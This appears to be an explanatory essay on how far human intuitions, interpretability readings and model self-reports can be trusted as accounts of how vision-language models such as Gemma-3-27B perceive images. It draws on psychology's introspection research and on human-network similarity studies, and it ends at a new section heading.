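# The reliability of introspective reports about how AI systems perceive the world

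## How a trained network takes in an image, and who makes claims about it

An introspective report is a statement that a person makes about their own mind by attending to it, such as "I recognised her by her walk" or "I didn't notice the sign". Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how far to trust such statements. Similar statements about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems perceive now come from people and from the systems themselves. Someone sees a model miss a bicycle in a photograph and explains that the bicycle was hard to make out. Someone else asks the model how it arrived at its answer and gets a fluent account of looking at the wheels first. It is unclear what either explanation is based on. The system's developers cannot settle the matter as the designers of most machines could, because nobody designed the part of the system that interprets the image.

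### Grown systems

A neural network, the kind of system behind current AI models, is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gemma-3-27B, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, has a little over 27 billion of them. It is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The programmer of an ordinary program writes down what it does, whereas Gemma's developers chose the layout of the arithmetic, collected the data and picked a procedure for adjusting the parameters. The procedure repeatedly fed the network some data, measured how far the output was from a target, and shifted the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the training data at 14 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text or image. The target at each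 step was the set of probabilities that a second model, the teacher, gave to the possible next tokens. These targets do not specify what any number inside the network should represent.

Researchers therefore call these systems grown. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits the phrase "grown more than they are built" to Chris Olah, a fellow co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and compares AI developers to gardeners. A gardener who picks the species, waters it and puts up a trellis decides roughly where the plant grows, but not its exact shape. Similarly, an AI developer sets the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the working mechanisms emerge from these. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) that one can water a tomato plant and weed around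 it and still have no idea how it works. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the parameters to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read, and remarked that a neural network lacks the source code that normally goes with it.

Anyone who downloads Gemma can print out every parameter and every intermediate result, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the numbers don't come with an explanation of what they mean. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers have to design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

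### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone gives Gemma-3-27B a photo of a dog beside a bicycle and asks, "What animal is this?" Software first resizes the photo to 896 by 896 pixels. The Gemma Team found that resizing to this fixed square can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, so it added an optional routine that cuts pictures prone to these problems into crops and enlarges each one.

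The square then goes to the vision encoder, a separate network of about 417 million parameters that had already been trained. The Gemma Team left those parameters unchanged while training the language model. The encoder cuts the square into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 1,152 numbers (architecture printout in Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). Twenty-seven rounds of arithmetic revise these lists and pass information between patches, so the list for a patch of brown fur can come to include information about the ear next to it.

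Next, an averaging step merges each block of four by four patches into one, which leaves 256 lists, and a further multiplication converts each list to the length the language model uses. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a smaller Gemma 3 model with the same encoder. In the 27B model, each converted list has 5,376 numbers. These 256 lists are the image tokens. Each one corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels in the resized picture, although after the mixing it also carries information from elsewhere in the picture.

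Text reaches the network in fewer steps than an image does. A tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the network, splits the question into pieces from a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries. A short, common word such as "dog" is likely to be a single entry, while a rare word is split into several. For each piece, the network receives a list of 5,376 numbers from a table. Because it does not receive letters, any information it has about spelling, such as the "o" in the middle of "dog", must come from training.

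The language model receives a single sequence, with image tokens first and question tokens after. It processes the sequence in 62 layers, each a round of computation that takes the previous round's results as its input. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets one position draw information from others. Each image token can draw on every other image token, which Ji compares to a jigsaw in which every piece connects with every other. Text positions can draw only on what came before them. Since the question follows the picture, the image tokens cannot draw on the question, as Gu and colleagues point out. The model therefore computes the same image tokens whether the question concerns the dog or the bicycle, whereas a person with a new question about a photograph would look at it again. The later text positions have to get whatever the answer needs from those image tokens.

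After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list at the final position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks an entry, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

The encoders described in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) accept images of varying proportions, and the maximum number of tokens per image ranges from 70 to 1,120.

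### Reading the numbers in between

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of its input. For the image token that covers the dog's head, the activation at layer 30 is a list of 5,376 numbers. For the picture alone, the network computes 256 such lists at each of its 62 layers, or about 85 million numbers, before it produces the first word of its answer.

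*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model maintains at each position and that serves as a shared memory for all the layers. Each layer reads the current values and writes its own contribution back. For a word of text, the stream initially holds little more than the word's identity. By the last layer, the software can read a prediction of the next token from it.

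To make sense of these numbers, researchers look for features, which are units or directions in activation space that respond to some property of the input. The simplest candidate is a single unit, or neuron. Amodei recounts that early work on vision models found neurons for cars and for wheels, and that the car detector drew on wheel detectors that were active just below the car. In language models, most neurons turned out to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises as the network fitting more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers separate these directions with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set.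 Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides these tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

An activation *h* can be treated as an arrow in a space of 5,376 dimensions, and the direction for "dog" as an arrow *v* of length one in the same space. The product *h · v* then measures how far the activation extends in the dog direction. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found such directions in a small Gemma 3 model by recording the activation for a word and subtracting the average over 100 other words. They then adjusted a plain grey image until its activations pointed the same way as the word's, and showed the result to a different model, GPT-5. Given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised about half the animals and 70% of the seasons in images made from the first layer. Failures mean little in this design, since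 the search for an image may have gone badly. The successes are stronger evidence that Gemma matches pictures with words, which nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

A probe depends less on how the network organises information. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one given piece of information from activations. For example, the researcher collects activations for photographs with and without a dog, trains the classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on new photographs. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, although the network may not use it. That information can also differ from what the model writes. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a task in which a model has to match a point on an object in one picture with the corresponding point in another. On points that have no ready name, Gemma-3-12B scored 28.4 for its best written answers and 33.5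 for a direct reading of its internal representations. The gap is modest, but it suggests that a model's answers can understate what it has taken in.

### What "perceive" means

Here, "perceive" means taking in information from an input and using it to act or answer, whether or not any feeling goes with it. By that standard, Gemma-3-27B perceives common objects well. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave it generated pictures of 150 everyday concepts, and it named 147 correctly.

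Whether Gemma experiences anything when it processes a picture of a dog is a separate question. The Anthropic study of the global workspace distinguishes information that a system can report and reason with from subjective experience, and takes no position on the latter. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also sets experience aside. A claim about which parts of a photograph influenced an answer can be true or false whether or not the system has experiences.

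### Who makes the claims

Claims about how these systems perceive come from a person's intuition, from a person's reading of internal features, or from the model's own self-report.

Intuition is the oldest of these and needs no equipment. Hart, in *How AIs See Our World*, retells an experience of the artist Elisa Giardina Papa, who signed up to label pictures for training an AI. One picture showed a woman on a couch, and the pattern on her T-shirt resembled the pattern on the couch. The system could not separate the woman from the couch. Giardina Papa imagined that, to the algorithm, the woman was leaking into the couch and the couch into the woman. This is a guess based on how similar patterns run together for a human eye. The system may have failed for that reason or for one that nobody would think of. Guesses of this kind easily become anthropomorphic projection, the assumption that a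 system perceives, finds things hard or fails as a person would.

Hart also mentions the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who in 1934 invited readers to consider the world of a tick, which relies on pressure, smell and temperature. That exercise starts with the signals that reach the animal, but for Gemma it would start with 256 lists of numbers, and it is hard to say what to imagine next.

A researcher who reads features starts from the network's numbers, looking up which inputs make a feature respond, and then names the feature. Google DeepMind's announcement of its tools shows one with the caption "This feature seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails." The responses are measured, but the caption is an interpretation, as the word "seems" indicates. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks often rely on concepts that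 are not obvious to people, so the nearest human word may cover only part of what a feature responds to.

A self-report is a statement that a model makes about its own perception or internal states. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to name the main object in a picture and to say whether an experimenter had planted a concept in its activations. In one trial, it correctly answered that it saw a laptop and that the planted concept was "airplane". But it generated this answer one token at a time, as it does any other, and Lindsey notes that language models' training data include many examples of people introspecting. A model can learn from these examples to sound introspective without introspecting.

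### Accuracy and grounding

Lindsey proposes tests for self-reports, two of which also apply to claims by people. A report is accurate if it describes the internal state or process correctly. It is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report.

A report can pass the first test and fail the second. Lindsey's example is a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, since nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, but the model learned to say it in training, without inspecting its own architecture. A network of some other design, trained on the same sentences, would presumably call itself a transformer too. Similarly, the model introduces itself as Gemma in a sample dialogue in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. It gets its name right because the developers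 removed examples of mistaken self-identification from its training data.

A report can also be grounded but wrong. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is grounded, because its reading follows the temperature, but every reading is wrong. To find out whether a model's report is grounded, one has to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Lindsey does this by concept injection, which means adding the direction for a known concept to a model's activations and then asking the model whether it notices anything.

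Even before any experiment, some of people's claims do better on these tests than others. If engineers replaced Gemma's encoder, an outsider's intuition about how it picks out the dog would not change. The intuition might still be accurate, by luck or because the person and the network happen to work alike, but somebody would have to check. A feature label does depend on the network, because the researcher based it on the feature's recorded responses, so the main doubt is whether the label is accurate.

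Lindsey adds a condition to exclude self-reports that are accurate and grounded but that the model merely inferred from its own output. For example, a model might infer from its own odd replies that a user has tricked it past its safeguards. This statement would be true and would depend on the model's state, but anyone with the transcript could have said the same. It would not show privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

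## Human introspection and the argument from one's own case

People who guess how a vision-language model takes in a picture seldom give an argument for the guess. It is not hard to supply one, though:

1. I know by introspection how I see.
2. The system does the same visual task about as well as I do.
3. Systems that do the same task equally well do it in the same way.
4. So my own seeing tells me how the system sees.

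The argument comes from an old answer to how anyone knows that other people have minds. John Stuart Mill argued in 1865 that other people have bodies like one's own and behave as one does, so they presumably have feelings too. The usual objection is that this generalises from a single case, but shared biology makes up for much of that weakness when the comparison is between people. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, remarks that human feet vary a good deal but all have skin on the outside and stout bones at the heel, and doubts that experience varies far more than bodies do. Gemma-3-27B has no retina, visual cortex or biological ancestry, so in its case the argument has to rely on equal performance instead of shared anatomy.

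The argument also requires "how" to mean the same thing throughout. "How I see" might mean what a scene looks like to me, what in the scene led me to my answer, or what my visual system did to get there. People are probably best at reporting what things look like. But someone who explains why a model missed a bicycle is making a claim about causes and processing, so the first premise has to hold for that kind of self-knowledge.

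### Causes people do not notice

The best-known evidence against trusting people about the causes of their own judgements is a shop study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

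In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, students gave the target word 20% of the time, compared with 10% without the pairs. When asked why, students said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. They hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could still recall them.

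Nisbett and Wilson think such answers come from a theory about what usually causes what. Their evidence includes an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version then saw the missing description and predicted much the same effect. If people who went through a process give the same account of it as people who did not, the account doesn't require inside knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a report as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description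 of the situation. This is close to the test for privileged access that Lindsey applies to language models.

None of these experiments is about how people see. Nisbett and Wilson considered it more or less settled that perception is opaque to introspection, and thought it would be absurd to ask people how far they had relied on converging parallel lines when judging depth. They wanted to show that judgement and choice are about as opaque. They also noticed that questions about perception or memory usually leave people stumped, while questions about likes and dislikes get fluent answers. Explanations of a model's mistakes tend to be fluent too. For example, "The bicycle was hard to make out" gives a plausible cause, but a person can come up with it without knowing how humans or machines recognise a bicycle.

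There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics who cite the stockings experiment mistake the causes of a decision for the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. For example, a shopper might correctly report comparing two pairs and finding the last one finer, without knowing that its position made it seem finer.

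This seems a fair defence of the shopper. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to and what they currently sense, and know their own feelings and plans better than an observer does. But this defence does little to support the argument from one's own case. If people can report the steps they were conscious of but not what led them from one step to the next, they cannot use introspection to explain what led a machine from one step to the next.

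### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking result holds only for the group. Nobody can show that a particular shopper was wrong, since that shopper might have picked the same pair wherever it lay. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to avoid this problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked the person to explain the choice.

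People noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% counting everything they said later. In most of the other trials, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some of those reasons fitted only the face they had not chosen. Raters who did not know which pictures had been swapped found the explanations for swapped pictures as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. A few explanations fitted the face the person had originally chosen, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness". Hall (2010) reports the same effect for jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

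Some of these people seem to have noticed the swap but politely said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran a computer version of the experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs while a camera measured their pupils. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but correctly identified 84% after the experimenters explained the trick. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupils widened on swapped trials even when the person made no comment.

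The evidence for covert noticing is weaker for faces, which were the original material. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants identified only 43% of the swapped faces afterwards, and only 29% of those they had not objected to at the time. Their pupils still widened, so something in them registered the mismatch, but they may not have known about it. Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people still miss false feedback even when the experimenter has told them to look for it. So covert noticing probably explains a good part of choice blindness, and more of it for distinctive photographs than for similar faces.

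Who is right matters less for the argument from one's own case than one might expect. Eight of the ten silent participants in the photograph experiment said that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. If they knew about the swap, their introspection was working, but they still made up the reasons they gave aloud. Either way, people can give a confident and detailed explanation that doesn't describe how they chose.

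### Mistakes about how things look

Schwitzgebel denies that people know what their visual field is like even while they are looking at it. This challenges a defender of the first premise who gives up the claim about causes and relies only on current experience. When Schwitzgebel asks people, most say that they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. But the eye picks up precise shape and colour only in a central region of one or two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

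Schwitzgebel borrows a demonstration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person keeps their eyes on a point straight ahead, holds a playing card they haven't seen at arm's length off to the side, and slowly moves it inwards. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

The card measures what people can see, and Schwitzgebel concedes that experience might be richer than that, since the brain could fill in detail from memory and expectation. The main argument is therefore that people misjudge their peripheral vision because they habitually look straight at whatever they are wondering about. When they wonder whether the stapler at the edge of the desk looks clear, they glance at it, and it does. They do the same with the pen and conclude that everything is clear at once. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Notes to Introspection*,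 describes a related mistake called the refrigerator-light illusion, after the child who believes that the light is always on because it is on every time the child checks. According to Schwitzgebel, most people who practise attending to the edge of their visual field without looking there come to agree that the clear area is tiny and keeps moving.

It is a little awkward for a case against introspection to rely on what people find when they introspect more carefully. Schwitzgebel answers that if the careful observers are mistaken, then patient, sincere introspection in calm conditions has gone wrong, which is what the argument set out to show. This answer works only if the two sides really disagree, rather than each correctly describing a different experience. Real disagreement is more likely, given how similar human eyes are.

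Schwitzgebel allows that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright red object directly ahead. But these cases are not representative of what people claim to know about their vision, and being right about them doesn't reveal how perception works. Someone can be certain of experiencing red without knowing how the visual system keeps a red apple looking red under a blue lamp.

### Better interviews

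Some psychologists have more confidence in people's reports about their own minds. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports deserve a place in science as a source of data "combinable with other data". *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, a text on the psychologist Russell Hurlburt's website, quotes them and contrasts their position with Nisbett and Wilson's. Hurlburt himself proposes narrowing what people are asked about and improving how they are asked. *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies* (Piccinini, 2010) describes his procedure. A participant carries a beeper that goes off at random moments and writes down what was in their experience just before each beep. The next day an investigator goes through the notes with them, asks for more detail and corrects apparent mistakes.

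The random timing makes it harder for people to choose moments that suit their theories about themselves. The short interval leaves less time to forget, and people report only what they experienced, not why. *Describing Inner Experience?* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, 2007) is a book-length debate between the method's inventor and its critic about whether these precautions are enough.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested an interview method on choice blindness in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeating the card trick with 30 people. For one of the three swapped choices, the interviewer laid the picture face down and spent about half an hour leading the person back through the moment of choosing, with questions such as "What happens after this?" and never "Why?". People detected 80% of the swaps with the interview, against 33% without it. They also gave much fuller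 descriptions of how they had chosen, such as looking at the whole face and then zooming in on the mouth, or picturing one face laid over the other.

The difference is large, though the sample is small and the interviewer knew which cards were false. The result is mainly about memory. To detect a swap, a person has to remember which face they chose, and spending half an hour recalling a face should help with that. The experiment did not test whether anybody had zoomed in on a mouth. An eye-tracker could have recorded where and when people looked, although the tracing would be harder to confirm.

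Schwitzgebel finds no robust evidence yet that training makes people's introspection reliable, and experts also disagree with one another. Participants in a summer seminar for philosophers of mind spent a week on whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond images and feelings, then voted seventeen to eight that it does. Careful methods probably improve reports of what people were looking at and thinking about, but nobody has yet shown that these methods give access to the processing that turns an image into a recognised object.

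### Why other people seem transparent

Other people's judgements often seem easy to understand, which is odd if self-knowledge is this patchy. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner suggest that people overestimate how well they understand such judgements. They asked online respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a radiologist, or an algorithm, examines MRI scans to diagnose a disease. The average was 4.69 for the radiologist and 3.17 for the algorithm. Among other respondents, who had to explain the process in detail before rating it, the averages were 2.94 and 2.61, so most of the gap disappeared. The results were similar for judges and recruiters.

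Bonezzi and colleagues think that people use their own reasoning to fill in the radiologist's. In a further experiment, they told some respondents that ordinary people find it easy to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. Respondents who heard that it was easy overrated their understanding of a judge more. After they tried to explain the judge's method, their ratings fell by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 points for those who heard that it was hard. What respondents heard had no reliable effect on their ratings for an algorithm. In another experiment, describing how they differed from a radiologist reduced people's overestimate of their understanding from 1.06 points to 0.36.

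People seem to reason from their own case, and they do it more for those who resemble them. Respondents projected less onto the algorithm, which is mildly reassuring about machines, but they were thinking of a nameless diagnostic program. A model that discusses a holiday photograph in fluent sentences may seem much more like themselves, so they might project onto it more. The ratings also measured how well people felt they understood, so a low rating for the algorithm doesn't mean their ideas about it were correct.

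### One task, many methods

Even someone who knew exactly how they see would still have to show that a system that performs as well as they do uses the same method. Systems often do about as well as people on easy tasks, such as Gemma's naming of everyday objects, but a score only counts right answers. If a person and a model each name 90 pictures out of 100 correctly, they may have failed on the same ten pictures or on twenty different ones. Failing on the same pictures would be some evidence of a shared method, but equal scores are hardly any.

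Two people can agree on every answer and still use different methods. To decide whether 4,716 is divisible by 9, one person divides and gets 524 with no remainder. Another adds the digits, gets 18, and answers yes because 18 is divisible by 9. The two methods agree for every whole number, because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. Even if the first person had flawless introspection, they would be mistaken if they inferred that the second person also divides.

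The vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes what a system computes, which procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out that procedure. Different procedures can give the same right answers, but mistakes and the time people take can help tell them apart. For example, someone with a shaky nine times table will make mistakes when testing whether a number is divisible by nine if they divide, but not if they add its digits.

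No test can check whether a person and a model agree on every possible picture. A colour picture of 896 by 896 pixels consists of 2,408,448 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible pictures has about 5.8 million digits. Most of them are noise, but a test covers only a tiny fraction even of the photographs that somebody might really take. A person and a model that agree on the test may still disagree on the next unusual picture.

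A person's eyes move around a scene and collect fine detail from one small region at a time, whereas Gemma's encoder is designed to take in the whole picture at a uniform resolution. The mistaken belief that we see a whole scene sharply at once therefore describes the encoder's input better than it describes human vision. Someone who projected that belief onto Gemma would be right on this point, but only by luck.

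A more modest version of the premise is worth taking seriously, because very different systems can develop similar solutions to the same task. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar eyes with a lens and a retina, although the octopus has no blind spot because its nerve fibres run behind the retina. Gemma also learned largely from pictures and text that people made, which is another reason to expect some overlap with human perception. But these reasons only support similarity as a hypothesis, and the overlap may be close for dogs and bicycles but poor for something else.

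### The bat and the tick

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is the most famous discussion of how much people can learn about other minds from their own experience. Many bats navigate by emitting high-pitched cries and perceiving the echoes. A person can try to imagine being a bat by picturing themselves with webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down all day. Nagel argues that they would learn at most what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat, because they can draw only on human experience to imagine it.

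In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Nagel is pessimistic about people knowing how echolocation feels, but more hopeful about them understanding its structure. From the bat's behaviour and anatomy, people can work out that its sonar distinguishes the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects. At the end of the essay, he proposes an "objective phenomenology", which would describe at least part of what an experience is like in terms that make sense to beings who could never have it. He thinks it is no use telling someone blind from birth that red is like the sound of a trumpet, but that the structural features of vision might be easier to convey.

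If "perceive" is meant in its functional sense, the question about Gemma is like a question about the structure of the bat's sonar. An outsider can investigate which differences between pictures the system registers and what it does with them. Nagel's criticism of imagination still applies, however. In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, Wolfram altered the numbers inside an image generator, asked it for a cat in a party hat, and treated the increasingly strange results as the mental imagery of an alien mind. The experiment shows how the network's output changes with its parameters. But people see the resulting pictures with human eyes, so the pictures do not show how an image would register with the network.

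Von Uexküll's work on the tick is a better model than trying to imagine being the animal. He used the word *Umwelt* for the part of an animal's environment that its senses pick up and its actions deal with. The smell of butyric acid, which mammals give off, makes the tick let go of its twig. The touch of hair sets it crawling, and warmth makes it bore into the skin. The tick will then drink liquids other than blood if they are at the right temperature, so it evidently does not go by taste. An observer can establish all of this by changing one condition at a time and watching the tick.

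Yetter-Chappell, in *Low-Res Consciousness*, applies a similar approach to experience, combining what perceivers report with what is known about their senses. A lavender water bottle at the edge of the visual field looks coloured, but no particular colour. The outer retina has far fewer of the cells that respond to colour, and later processing averages away more of the detail. Because the report and the physiology agree, Yetter-Chappell concludes that the experience itself doesn't specify a shade. Other senses leave different things unspecified. A barn owl can locate a sound to within two or three degrees, while a person may hear only that a baby is crying somewhere to the right. If owls could reflect on their hearing, they might find it inconceivable that a sound could be heard so vaguely.

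Yetter-Chappell then argues that there is no principled limit to how much an experience could leave out, and that some possible creature might therefore see a triangle with no particular proportions. The functional version of this claim is much less controversial, since a list of numbers inside a computer can record that an object is red and round without recording whether it is smooth.

Gemma has to discard some information about the pictures it receives. An 896 by 896 colour picture takes up about 19.3 million bits. After the averaging step, everything the language model receives about the picture has to pass through 256 lists of 1,152 numbers, which take up only about 9.4 million bits even at 32 bits per number. There are far fewer possible sets of lists than possible pictures, so some different pictures must produce exactly the same image tokens. Nothing later in the network can tell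 those pictures apart, whatever the user asks. The count proves that such pictures exist but doesn't show what they look like, and many of them may differ only in noise that no person would notice either. Tests are needed to find out which visible differences disappear.

### Reports as data

What people say about their own perception is still useful. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett sets out a method for handling it called heterophenomenology, meaning the study of how things seem to someone else. The investigator records what a person says, interprets it as an expression of what the person believes, and compiles from it a description of the world as it seems to them, without yet asking whether the beliefs are true. Dennett compares the investigator to an anthropologist who writes down everything a tribe believes about its forest god without worshipping the god or calling the believers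 liars. The investigator then tries to explain why the person has these beliefs. Sometimes the explanation will be that things inside the person are roughly as they say, but not always.

On this approach, the stocking shoppers are authorities on how the stockings seemed to them. Psychologists must then explain why the last pair seemed finer, and its position may be the reason. Similarly, a person who seems to see a whole desk clearly believes that their visual field is wide and sharp, and their habit of glancing at whatever they wonder about could explain the belief. Schwitzgebel thinks Dennett is too generous in holding that people are nearly infallible about their experience when interpreted charitably. Other philosophers object that the method deals with beliefs about experience and leaves out the experience itself. This objection is serious for a theory of consciousness but matters less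 when the question is what information a system takes in and uses.

Dennett also tried the method on a machine. Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, told boxes from pyramids by finding edges in a camera image and classifying the corners where they met. Dennett imagined a Shakey that could answer questions about how it did this. It might reply that it scans long strings of zeros and ones, that it draws lines around the boundaries between light and dark, or that some things just look boxy. Each reply could be acceptable at some level of description. An engineer could judge the replies by comparing them with Shakey's program, which people had written and could read, but there is no such program for what an AI system learns in training.

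People's intuitions about machines can be treated the same way. When the artist Giardina Papa imagined the woman on the couch leaking into the upholstery, that was good evidence of how the picture struck her, but only a hypothesis about the algorithm. The hypothesis was testable. If the matching patterns caused the failure, it should not have happened if the woman had worn a plain T-shirt.

The argument from one's own case needs to replace its third premise with evidence that people and the model share structure for the kind of picture in question. They would have to treat the same pictures as alike, confuse the same ones, and fail when the same details disappear. Researchers have begun to look for this evidence by comparing the similarity judgements of people and models. The human judgements come from tasks such as picking the odd one out of three pictures, which participants can do without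 knowing how they do it.

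## Whether vision models sort and misjudge images as people do

Most people shown photographs of a piece of ginger, a bowl of granola and a clothes iron would presumably pick the iron as the one least like the other two. They might pick it because the others are food, or because the others are brown and lumpy. We can't tell which from a single answer, but we can from many answers about overlapping sets of pictures, because the two reasons lead to different choices when a pine cone or a glass of milk replaces one of the pictures.

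This is the odd-one-out task. A network can do it too, without producing any text. The researcher records the network's activations for the three pictures and computes the dot product *h · h′* for each pair. The pair with the largest product counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

### From choices to dimensions

To recover the reasons behind the choices, researchers give each object a short list of weights, one for each dimension, and adjust the weights until they predict the recorded choices. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. Here is an example with invented numbers and only two dimensions:

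| | Person: food | Person: lumpy | Network: food | Network: lumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Granola | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Iron | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The similarity of ginger and granola is 0.78 for both the person (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) and the network (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8). The iron's similarity to either food is below 0.1 for both. Raising *e* to the power of each similarity and dividing by the total for the three pairs turns the similarities into probabilities. The person picks the iron with a probability of 52%, and the network with a probability of 50%.

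The person and the network both picked the iron, but for different reasons. Deleting the food dimension lowers the person's probability of picking it to 34%, about chance, while the network's hardly changes, at 49%.

In a real analysis, nobody specifies the dimensions in advance. The procedure starts with 150 columns of random weights and drops those in which hardly any object has a sizeable weight. It doesn't allow negative weights, so dimensions can't cancel each other out, and it pushes most weights towards zero, because most properties don't apply to most objects. People name the dimensions afterwards by looking at the pictures with the highest weights on each one.

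Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this procedure to 4.7 million choices people made about 1,854 objects. They compared the result with that for VGG-16, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They used the network's second-to-last layer to compute 20 million choices among 24,102 pictures of the same objects. The procedure reduced the human choices to 68 dimensions and the network's to 70.

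The dimensions differ in kind, even though the totals are similar. Two experts rated each one without knowing whether it came from people or from a network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, meaning they concerned what a thing is, such as food or an animal. A much larger share of the network's dimensions were visual, such as round, green or stringy, or a mix of visual and semantic. Four other networks also leaned towards the visual, though one of them, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, did so less than the others.

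### A dimension that looked like "animal"

Many of VGG-16's dimensions seemed easy to understand, and Mahner and colleagues checked them in three ways. Heat maps showed that each dimension responded to the relevant part of a picture. Images generated to maximise a dimension fitted the label people had given it. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly affected the dimensions one would expect from their labels.

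The comparison with people was less reassuring. The researchers matched each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. Correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually for the rest. The researchers also looked for pictures that scored high on one side of a pair and low on the other. In a pair that seemed to be about animals, the animals that scored high on the human dimension mostly scored low on the network's, which was also high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Perhaps the training photographs often showed animals behind bars, though the study did not test this. A dimension for string also included other thin, curvy things.

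Only the pictures on which people and the network disagree show that "animal" is the wrong name for the first dimension. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring pictures would have chosen that name, which does fit those pictures.

Mahner and colleagues also ran the deletion test from the ginger example on 10 million real triplets. For a sizeable share of the triplets on which people and the network agreed, their choices depended on different dimensions. This is direct evidence that, at least for this network, equal performance doesn't imply a shared method.

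The comparison may be unfair to VGG-16, because people who judge similarity have already recognised the objects and can draw on everything they know about them. Mahner and colleagues concede that the human visual system may also rely mostly on visual properties to recognise an object. If so, the study has not shown that people and networks recognise objects differently. But people who guess how a model processes a photograph have also already recognised what is in it, and they are likely to project that understanding onto the model.

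### What models share with one another

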